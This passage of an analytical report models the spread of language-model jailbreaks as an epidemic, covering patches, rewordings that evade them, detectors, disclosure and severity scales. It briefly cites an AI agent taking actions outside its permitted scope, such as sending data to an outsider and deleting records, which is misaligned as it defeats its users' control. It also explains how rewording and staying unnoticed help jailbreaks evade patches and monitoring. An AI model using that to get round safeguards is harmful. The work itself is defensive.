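She and colleagues show that the table of basic reproduction numbers within and between communities is itself a next-generation matrix. The local numbers can therefore be calculated without a new model, by adjusting the matrix for current susceptibility and combining it with current case counts. For example, the forum contributes 3.0 of the chat's local number of 3.5, and without arrivals from the forum, the number of holders in the chat would fall.

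## How do patches and new model versions change the threshold?

Holders can lose a jailbreak one at a time, much as people recover from influenza independently of one another, but a patch can disable every copy at once. A next-generation matrix doesn't distinguish these cases, because it contains only the average number of new holders that each holder causes. Two jailbreaks with the same matrix can therefore end very differently.

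### One patch for every copy

Suppose that a jailbreak starts with one holder and that the number of holders grows at rate r, reaching e^(rt) after t days. The developer patches it completely at a random time, at a constant rate d, so the average wait for a patch is 1/d days. (This is a simple illustration, and the rates in it are invented.)

The chance that no patch has arrived by day t is e^(−dt), so the average number of holders on that day is e^(rt) × e^(−dt), or e^((r − d)t). This is the same average we would get if holders lost the jailbreak individually at rate d. In both cases, a holder creates r new holders a day for an average of 1/d days, so R = r/d, and R crosses 1 when the patch rate equals the growth rate.

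Individual outbreaks can be very different depending on whether holders recover one by one or a patch ends every case at once, even when the average number of holders is the same. Suppose each holder passes the jailbreak on at a rate r of 0.2 per day and patches take 10 days on average, so that the recovery rate d is 0.1 per day and R is 2. Starting from one holder, the average after 30 days is about 20 holders in both cases. If holders recover individually, about half of the outbreaks have died out by chance and the others average 39 holders. If a patch ends every case at once, 95% of the outbreaks are over and the remaining 5% average about 400 holders.

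If users stop using a jailbreak only one at a time, an outbreak with R above 1 that survives its first weeks will probably keep growing until it runs short of interested users. A patch eventually ends every outbreak, whatever R is, so once patches are included, an R above 1 no longer means that the jailbreak can persist.

R still affects how large outbreaks get before they end. A jailbreak needs ln(x)/r days to reach x holders, and the chance that the developer hasn't patched it by then is

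e^(−d × ln(x)/r) = x^(−d/r) = x^(−1/R).

At r = 0.2, reaching 1,000 holders takes about 35 days. The chances for different patch times are:

| Average wait for a patch | R | Chance of passing 100 holders | Chance of passing 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 million |
| 5 days | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 days | 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 20 days | 4 | 32% | 18% |

Patching in 2 days instead of 10 makes an outbreak of 1,000 holders a million times less likely. The chance of an outbreak that large changes smoothly as R passes 1, but the average outbreak size does not. When R is below 1, the average is 1/(1 − R), the same as for chains of ordinary infections. When R is 1 or above, rare, very large outbreaks make the average grow without limit in theory, though in practice it cannot exceed the number of users who want the jailbreak.

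Nobody should take the 3 in 100 million literally, because it assumes that no jailbreak ever escapes the developer's attention. Suppose the developer patches 99% of jailbreaks in 2 days on average but overlooks the other 1%, which take 60 days on average. The chance that a jailbreak passes 1,000 holders is then about 0.6%, and nearly all of that comes from the overlooked ones. A developer that wanted to prevent large outbreaks would learn more from its slowest patches than from its average. (Luck in sharing matters less. If each holder passes the jailbreak on at random moments instead of at a steady rate, 3 in 100 million becomes about 1 in 10 million and the 3% hardly changes.)

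In the model, a developer is also no more likely to notice a popular jailbreak than an obscure one. If instead each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of revealing the jailbreak to the developer, for instance in a conversation flagged by monitoring, the chance of it spreading beyond x holders is about e^(−0.001x/r). That is 0.7% for 1,000 holders and practically zero for 10,000. When patches arrive at random after 10 days on average, regardless of popularity, the chance of spreading beyond 10,000 is 1%. A jailbreak's popularity would thus limit its spread, unless its holders were careful. If each holder were one-tenth as likely to reveal it, the chance of spreading beyond 1,000 would be 61%.

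### Patches that block only part of the spread

Many patches are incomplete, but an incomplete patch, like a vaccine, can still stop the spread if it prevents more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of new cases. When R is 5, that fraction is 80%. In the worked example with casual holders and sharers, where R was 1.04, preventing 4% of new cases would be enough.

A partial patch that brings R below 1 stops the spread only gradually. If it lowers R to 0.8 while 1,000 people have a working copy of the jailbreak, about 4,000 more people will get one before the spread ends, whereas none would after a complete patch.

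Developers and researchers usually measure a patch by the share of attempts it blocks, which can overstate how much spread it prevents, because users can try again. If a patch cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 100% to 10% per attempt, a user who tries once has a 10% chance of success, but a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An R of 5 before the patch would fall to 0.5 if every user tried once, but only to 3.3 if every user tried ten times. This assumes that attempts are independent. A classifier that blocks a text once may well block it every time, so trying again would not help.

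Filters that developers could add to a model in 2023 were far too weak by this standard. Shen and colleagues tested three of them, and the best, OpenAI's moderation tool, lowered the attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points. Even if the rate had started at only 50%, that drop would have prevented 18% of successes. A reduction of that size stops a jailbreak from spreading only if its R is below about 1.2.

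### Rewordings that get past the patch

A patch also gives holders a reason to look for a rewording that still works. Epidemiologists would call the rewording a variant and give it a separate row and column in the matrix. Suppose that a patch completely blocks the original jailbreak, that one holder in 100 finds a variant that gets past the patch and passes it to one other person, and that each holder of the variant then creates 1.5 new holders:

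| | Caused by one holder of the original | Caused by one holder of the variant |
|---|---|---|
| New holders of the original | 0 | 0 |
| New holders of the variant | 0.01 | 1.5 |

An outbreak doesn't necessarily follow the patch, even though the dominant eigenvalue is 1.5, above the usual threshold of 1. This is because nobody goes back from the variant to the original, which makes the matrix reducible. A typical holder of the original causes no new cases. Whether the spread resumes depends mostly on how many holders there are when the patch arrives.

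If there are 1,000, they produce about ten holders of the variant. With moderately uneven sharing (k = 1), each of those ten has about one chance in three of starting a lasting outbreak. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.01/3)^1000 = 96%.

If 100 users have the jailbreak when the developer patches it, the chance that someone gets round the patch is 28%, compared with 3% if only 10 have it. This gives the developer a second reason to patch quickly, since there will be far more attempts to get round a late patch.

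However, faster patching helps less against variants than against the original, because even a very small outbreak includes somebody who might find a variant. If we combine this example with the random patch times above, the jailbreak escapes about 10% of the time when patches take 10 days on average and about 0.6% of the time when they take 2. That is about an eighteenfold reduction, compared with a millionfold reduction in the chance that an outbreak of the original passes 1,000 holders. To reduce the risk further, the developer has to make variants rarer, for example by training a classifier on likely rewordings as well as on the text that users shared.

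The figure of one holder in 100 is a guess, and nobody appears to have measured it. The true figure could be much lower for a jailbreak that took experts months to build, and higher for one that any user can adapt.

### What patches achieved in 2023

OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, and Shen and colleagues tested it with jailbreaks that people had shared over the previous year. About 71% of those jailbreaks now worked less than 10% of the time. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

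They then reworded the most effective jailbreaks, which still succeeded 47.7% of the time:

| Share of words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

The average jailbreak in the survey was 555 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so 5% is about twenty words. The new safeguard apparently depended a good deal on exact wording, which would make variants easy to find in the two-strain example. But the researchers reworded only jailbreaks that had partly survived the update, so we don't know how many of the almost completely blocked ones would also have recovered.

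Some jailbreaks had a long time to spread before the update. The survey identified five that succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. If the number of people who had it doubled only once a month, that number would have grown 256-fold over 240 days.

Piet and colleagues point out that a developer can update a separate jailbreak classifier at any time, but retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its trained refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. To measure how much updating the classifier helps, they used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023.

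A detector trained on the first month's data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, as jailbreaks became less like its training examples. Weekly retraining largely prevented this. With the detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

Each week the detector labelled the latest prompts, and the researchers retrained it on those labels without any human labelling. This worked as well as retraining with correct human labels for every earlier prompt, because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the detector to recognise them. The method would fail for a completely new kind of jailbreak, because the detector would label it as harmless and then be retrained on that mistake.

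For those cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system, which separates the exploit from its payload, attaches the exploit to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. When both systems raised false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, this one missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector had missed. Its false alarms make it better suited to alerting human analysts than to blocking users.

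A detector's average miss rate can't show whether the R of any particular jailbreak is below 1. If every jailbreak got through 5.5% of the time, the detector would stop any jailbreak whose R without it is below about 18 (1/0.055). If instead 5.5% of jailbreaks always got through and the rest never did, the detector would do nothing to slow the first group, which users would then copy. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between.

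The study also assumed that users don't know about the detector and don't adapt their jailbreaks to it, but real users learn which texts stop working. Weekly retraining would still be fast enough to matter. At r = 0.2, the number of holders grows about fourfold in a week. A new model might take three months, and in that time the jailbreak could reach everyone who wanted it.

### The Fable 5 suspension

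The best-documented patch of 2026 followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. On 12 June the Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

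The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the administration stressed that the report came from a trusted and highly credible partner. Anthropic then gave a copy of the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said the company was not paying her. In comments that Willison (2026) quoted on a blog, she argued that the prompts had worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

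Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to recognise the technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As Moussouris's argument would suggest, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

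The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards before the controls ended, according to the Miami Herald. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the random-patch model, the suspension was a complete patch that came three days after the model's release. At r = 0.2, the number of people holding a jailbreak found on release day would have less than doubled by then. If Anthropic had left the model online for the 18 days until the controls ended, the number could have grown 37-fold. These figures are only illustrative, because the Amazon researchers had reported their technique and there is no sign that users were sharing it. Withdrawing a model also cuts off every legitimate user, so a developer can hardly do it for each new jailbreak.

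A 99% block would be enough to stop the spread for any R below 100, if each user tried the technique only once and nobody reworded it. But the 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in the Amazon report. A figure for rewordings would be more useful for predicting whether the technique could spread, but Anthropic has not published one.

Developers sometimes loosen their filters later. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. These safeguards were separate from the ones the Amazon researchers had bypassed. Loosening a filter could in principle let an old jailbreak work again, so a developer would need to retest the jailbreaks it had already patched.

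The developer also has to agree that there is something to patch. An AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such a dispute could delay a patch if the developer turns out to be wrong.

Patches don't stop people from finding new jailbreaks. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting work. For Fable 5, the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. These testers are unusually skilled and report what they find, but the chance that some jailbreak spreads widely depends heavily on how many new ones appear. Suppose ten new ones start to spread each month and patches take 10 days on average.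 If each has a 3% chance of passing 1,000 holders, the chance that at least one does so over a year is 98%.

### Jailbreaks that stay open for months

Some patches take much longer than any of these examples. Computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak technique more than seven months old still worked on many of the leading models, according to Futurism. In the random-patch model, if patches take 10 days on average, the chance of a seven-month delay is less than one in a billion, so such cases must have a different cause. Perhaps the developers hadn't noticed the technique, or had decided that blocking it wasn't worth the false alarms.

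A jailbreak called Inception may be a longer-lasting example. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates reports of security flaws, reports that Inception worked on Claude and other services. The centre notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and published the notice on 25 April. According to the notice, various companies changed their services in response, but Anthropic is not listed among those that sent a statement.

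*Anthropic* (iGuRu.gr, 2026), a December article on a Greek technology site, reported a security researcher's claim that the same prompts still worked on Claude, although Anthropic had marked the problem as resolved. The 2025 notice supports the claim that Claude was once vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic fixed the problem or whether Inception works now, so for now the rest of the story depends on one person's account.

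If the researcher is right, the patch may never have been complete, or it may have worked until a later version of Claude undid it. A new version normally blocks some old jailbreaks, but it also changes the model in many other ways, and the developer could reopen a gap by accident. People who had saved the jailbreak would then have a working copy again without anyone sending it to them, whereas people who recover from measles do not become infectious again.

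### New versions and the old ones they leave behind

Some evidence suggests that new versions block many existing jailbreaks. In 0DIN's catalogue, 11 entries worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The figure for Fable 5 is too low because the suspension cut the test short.

The comparison also favours newer models. Jailbreaks enter the catalogue because they worked on a model that was already available, so older models have had more people writing jailbreaks for them. A count on release day shows how many old jailbreaks still work on the new version, but it is a poor guide to how many new ones users will find.

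A new version stops a jailbreak only for the people who switch to it. In October 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described how journalists at the news site Transformer had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 after a long conversation and obtained an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. Anthropic had released at least two newer Opus models by then. Older versions stay available because customers build products around them, so a jailbreak that no longer works on the newest model can keep circulating among people who use an old one.

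Requests blocked by Fable 5's safeguards go to Opus 4.8, an older model on which far more of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked. This gap is smaller than it sounds because the safeguards are meant to keep dangerous requests away from the more capable model.

### Rival models with the same weakness

The Inception jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and a second jailbreak in the CERT Coordination Center's notice worked on seven of them. A patch from one company leaves the others exposed. The centre notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. DeepSeek, the only company with a statement in the notice, called Inception a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its safeguards.

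Suppose two models, A and B, share a weakness, and we group holders by the model they use. Each holder creates 0.7 new holders on the same model and 0.4 on the other, so R is 1.1. If A's developer patches the jailbreak completely, R falls to 0.7 and the jailbreak dies out among B's users too. One company's patch can therefore protect another company's model if the jailbreak can't keep spreading among that model's users alone.

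If each holder on B created 1.2 new holders there, the jailbreak would keep spreading on B after A was patched. B's users could then bring it back to A whenever a new version of A or a rewording of the jailbreak made it work there again.

A refuge from the patch matters most if the model there is nearly as capable as the patched one. According to Anthropic, other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match Fable 5's results in the Amazon report. Someone who wanted only those results could therefore have got them from another model throughout the suspension.

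### Models that users have downloaded

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have, so d is zero in the random-patch model. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working unless the user replaces the model. Cases end one at a time as users lose interest, as the ordinary next-generation matrix assumes.

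The comparison with an epidemic may therefore work best for downloaded models, except that their users often don't need a jailbreak. Without one, Dolly, an early model with public weights, answered 85.7% of the forbidden questions that Shen and colleagues asked it. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing and share the result. The modified model could spread from person to person much as a jailbreak does, and the original developer couldn't patch it.

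## Would this number help anyone decide what to do about a jailbreak?

Knowing R is useful only if a different value would change someone's decision, and often it wouldn't. A developer that can block a jailbreak in an afternoon without turning away innocent users should do so whatever R is. R matters more when the fix is disruptive, as it was when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone, or when a developer has more unfixed jailbreaks than people to work on them.

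### Comparing measures on one scale

A developer can patch sooner, a forum can take down posts, and users can stop forwarding jailbreaks to friends. We can use the matrix to compare how much each of these changes R. In the illustrative example of casual holders and sharers, if the jailbreak stayed usable for 20 days instead of ten, every entry in the matrix would double, and so would R, from 1.04 to 2.08.

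| Measure | R afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.08 |
| Casual holders pass it to half as many casual users | 1.96 |
| Forums take posts down early, halving what each sharer passes on | 1.45 |
| The developer patches in 10 days instead of 20 | 1.04 |
| Early takedowns and the faster patch together | 0.72 |

Over 90% of holders are casual, but halving what they pass to one another does little to reduce the spread, which depends on sharers passing the jailbreak to casual holders and casual holders passing it to sharers. An average over all holders would not show this. The takedowns and the faster patch each leave R above 1 on their own, but together they stop the spread. Neither the forum nor the developer could work this out from its own records.

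The threshold also gives the developer a target. If takedowns have brought R down to 1.45, the developer has to prevent 31% of the remaining new cases to reach the threshold of 1, and can weigh that against the false alarms a stricter classifier would cause.

A government could use the same calculation before ordering a model offline. If a new classifier takes two weeks to train, officials could estimate how many more people would get the jailbreak in that time. The estimate would be close to zero for a technique that nobody is sharing. But officials might reasonably worry more about who gets a jailbreak than about how many people do.

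### When one holder is enough

Developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack using AI as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. One capable attacker with a jailbreak might be enough to carry one out, and would have good reason not to share the jailbreak.

We can make this objection exact by giving each type of holder a harm weight, the average damage that one holder of that type goes on to do. Expected harm is each weight multiplied by the expected number of holders of that type, added up over all types. When R is below 1,

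expected harm = hᵀ(I − K)⁻¹x,

where h lists the harm weights, x lists the starting holders of each type, and (I − K)⁻¹ is the table of expected totals from earlier.

Take the halved version of the worked matrix, where R is 0.52, and add capable attackers, who pass the jailbreak to nobody:

| | Caused by one casual holder | Caused by one sharer | Caused by one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New casual holders | 0.15 | 4 | 0 |
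| New sharers | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0 |
| New attackers | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

R is still exactly 0.52, because the attackers' column contains only zeros. A chain that starts with one sharer has on average about nine ordinary holders and 0.016 attackers, or one attacker in every 63 chains. Suppose an ordinary holder does $100 of damage and an attacker does $1 million (a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion). The expected harm per chain is then about $900 from ordinary holders and $15,800 from attackers, so attackers account for 95% of the harm although they are only 0.2% of the holders.

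Choosing measures by their effect on R could therefore be a mistake. If casual holders stopped passing the jailbreak to other casual users, R would fall to 0.47, but expected harm would fall by only 3%. Identity checks that kept out half the attackers would cut expected harm by nearly half without changing R.

The same goes for choosing which jailbreak to fix first. In this invented set, ranking by R gives exactly the wrong order:

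| Jailbreak | R | Expected holders | Damage per holder | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces erotica, and 100,000 people want it | 3 | 94,000 | $1 | $94,000 |
| Helps with fraud, and 20 people start with it | 0.8 | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Helps with a weapon, and one attacker keeps it secret | 0 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |

Still, most attackers are probably not expert jailbreakers, and a jailbreak may reach them only by spreading. If one holder in 10,000 is a capable attacker, the chance that at least one attacker has the jailbreak is 0.1% with 10 holders, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. So R matters for dangerous jailbreaks too, until the first attacker gets a copy, unless that attacker found the jailbreak alone.

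A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows the harm weights. The $10 million depends on a probability and a cost, and either could be wrong by a factor of 100. Safety tests provide only some of the information needed to estimate them. *AI Security Leaderboard* graded answers for relevance and practical usefulness, but did not directly assess whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. It also cites research suggesting that the "jailbreak tax", the loss of ability a jailbreak can cause, disappears as models improve. If so, harm weights estimated on older models are too low for newer ones.

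*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading the worst action an AI agent took on a scale from 0 to 6. A 0 means the agent did only what its user asked, and a 6 means it took a chain of escalating actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record. In the paper's tests, one defence had an attack success rate of zero, but an agent using that defence still took an action outside its permitted scope. Similar grades for chatbot conversations could show which jailbreaks deserve a high weight, but a grade would still have to be converted into an amount of harm.

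### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in early July 2026. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws.

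The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. Each axis has a rough counterpart in the calculation above:

| Axis | What graders assess | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Harm weight |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks it works on | Harm weight, and how many people would want it |
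| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs once they know the technique | Chance that it works for someone who tries it |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | How many people have it or could find it now |

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's harm weight can therefore fall sharply even if neither the jailbreak nor the model changes.

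Adding the scores makes rough sense, even though expected harm is the number of holders multiplied by the harm each one does. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scale works roughly like a logarithm, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying. For example, a secret jailbreak with one holder scores zero for discoverability, which matches the logarithm of 1, also zero.

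None of the axes measures spread. Even discoverability describes only how easily an outsider can obtain a jailbreak today. Suppose one jailbreak is known only to a researcher who has reported it confidentially, and another, with an R of 3, is circulating in a private chat of 20 people. Both are hard for an outsider to obtain today. If the second keeps spreading at that rate, its fourth generation will have 1,620 new holders (20 × 3⁴).

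Graders could allow for this by raising the final level, because the sum of the scores sets only a minimum. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, a combination with other known jailbreaks, and the lack of any near-term fix. A jailbreak without a fix stays usable for longer, which raises every entry of the matrix. Evidence that R is well above 1 would be a sensible addition to these reasons.

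Software security already scores severity and likelihood separately. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that somebody will exploit it within the next 30 days. Like the second score, R would be a forecast to read alongside the CJS level.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity. One of their complaints is that developers mostly grade reports about their own models by unpublished rules, and have a reason to play down severity because they like to advertise that their models withstand testing. A shared scale doesn't remove that incentive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose appeals to an independent expert, with published totals of how often the developer's leadership overruled the expert.

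In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These match three of the CJS axes, and none measures spread. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another score, which includes a "blast radius", meaning the number of models and companies a jailbreak affects. This doesn't measure spread among users, since a jailbreak that works on ten models would have a large blast radius even if only one person had it.

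### Measures of how hard a model is to break

Most published figures describe models instead of individual jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attack gets help with chemical weapons, which in November 2026 was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how well a model resists common attack techniques with how readily it answers harmless questions, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

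*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, measures a model's security by how much an attacker must spend to break it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took less than $300 to break, but only the first person has to pay that. If R is 0.9, each discovery leads to ten holders on average, so the cost per holder is less than $30. A high cost therefore protects a model much less if the person who paid it shares the jailbreak.

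The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which was six hours for GPT-5.5. It has tested models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it may be better placed than anyone to compare search times across generations of safeguards. But those times depend on the testers' skill as well as the model, and testers learn from one model to the next.

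The cost and time needed to find a jailbreak mostly help predict how often new ones appear, while R helps predict how far each one spreads. A developer needs both for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic has published something close to a safety case for its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse. It covers the threats, the safeguards and the evidence that they work, including how well the company responds to new jailbreaks.

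Suppose a developer argued that two universal jailbreaks a year will escape its control, that each will reach ten people before a patch, and that one holder in 10,000 is a capable attacker. The chance that a capable attacker gets a jailbreak in a given year is then about 0.2%. If each jailbreak reached 1,000 people instead, the chance would be about 18%. A developer that has never measured spread can't tell which figure is closer, even if it has tested the model carefully. Checking such arguments seems to be the best use for R, because even a rough estimate could show that one fails.

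### Whether to publish a jailbreak

Publishing a jailbreak gives it to many people at once but may force the developer to patch it quickly. Reporting it privately avoids spreading it, but the developer may ignore the report, and meanwhile somebody else may find the same jailbreak.

Suppose publication creates 200 holders on the first day and the developer patches the jailbreak three days later. If the number of holders grows at 0.2 per day, about 360 people have it by then. Now suppose the finder reports it privately, and on each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody else finds it and starts sharing it. If the developer takes T days to patch it, the expected number of holders by then is s(e^(rT) − 1)/r, where s is 0.001 and r is 0.2:

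| Days until the developer patches it | Expected holders after a private report |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 2 |
| 56 | 370 |
| 60 | 810 |

By this count, the private report is better if the developer acts within about eight weeks. The 60-day average combines a 94% chance that nobody else has found the jailbreak with a 6% chance that somebody has, in which case it has about 14,000 holders on average.

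The case for publishing depends on R being above 1. If R is 0.8 even without a patch, each rediscovery leads to only five holders. If the developer then stayed silent for a year, there would be about two new holders on average, whereas publishing to 200 people could lead to up to 1,000. A slow response would still be bad practice, but it wouldn't justify publication.

These figures suit a private report with a deadline, long the custom in software security. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers used to wait a few months for a fix before publishing and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks are stricter. Anthropic's secrecy agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks, and neither programme clearly allows participants to tell another company about a jailbreak.

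That restriction could do harm when models share a weakness, because the jailbreak can keep spreading among a rival model's users after the first company patches its model. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks explicitly lets people report to other companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, developers in the forum have also shared collections of jailbreaks directly with each other, in confidence.

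Publication doesn't always lead to a patch. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a jailbreak isn't patched, the 200 initial holders keep sharing it. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, even a quick patch may come too late. If one holder in 10,000 is a capable attacker, there is already a 3.5% chance that a group of 360 holders includes at least one.

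### What outsiders would need to check an estimate

A developer could publish most of what goes into an estimate of R without revealing the jailbreak:

- its definition of a case, including which rewordings it counted as the same jailbreak and how reliably a copy had to work
- the number of new holders each week, and how it matched accounts to people
- how it detected them, with error rates and the dates of any changes
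- the generation intervals, and how it measured them
- the date of each patch and the share of attempts that still succeeded afterwards

With these, outsiders could recalculate R from the growth rate. Checking the full matrix would also require records of who probably copied from whom, which contain private information. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) offers a precedent for handling sensitive material. Its developers withhold the attack prompts, templates and code, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to examine. The timing of a release also matters, because announcing that a jailbreak is spreading fast would send people looking for it.

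Detection is probably the item that most needs checking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation straight after replying. The assessment records the kind of harm, a priority for human review and whether Claude refused. These records could help a developer separate holders from people whose copy of the jailbreak failed, and get a first idea of the harm weights. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

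The method is useful for finding misuse but not accurate enough to count cases of a rare jailbreak. If 100 conversations in a million involved the jailbreak, it might flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 others, so somebody would have to check the flagged conversations for the exploit itself. The assessments also improve as the models do. A new model could therefore increase recorded cases and make R appear to be above 1, even if people share the jailbreak as before.

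Developers may prefer not to write down an estimate of R. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. An internal memo with an estimate of R = 2 would be such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent clearinghouse that would collect reports, coordinate fixes and publish how often jailbreaks appear, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them.

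If the clearinghouse also published the number of holders at the time of each patch, anyone could make a rough estimate of R. In the random-patch model, the chance that an outbreak passes x holders is x^(−1/R), so the natural logarithm of the final size averages R. Four outbreaks that had reached 2, 5, 12 and 400 holders would give an estimate of (0.7 + 1.6 + 2.5 + 6.0)/4 = 2.7. Unlike the chain-size method for ordinary infections, this method can give a value above 1, because it assumes a patch ended each outbreak. It also assumes that every patch was complete, that popular jailbreaks were not patched sooner, and that all the jailbreaks had the same R. The standard error is half the estimate with four outbreaks and would be a tenth of it with 100.
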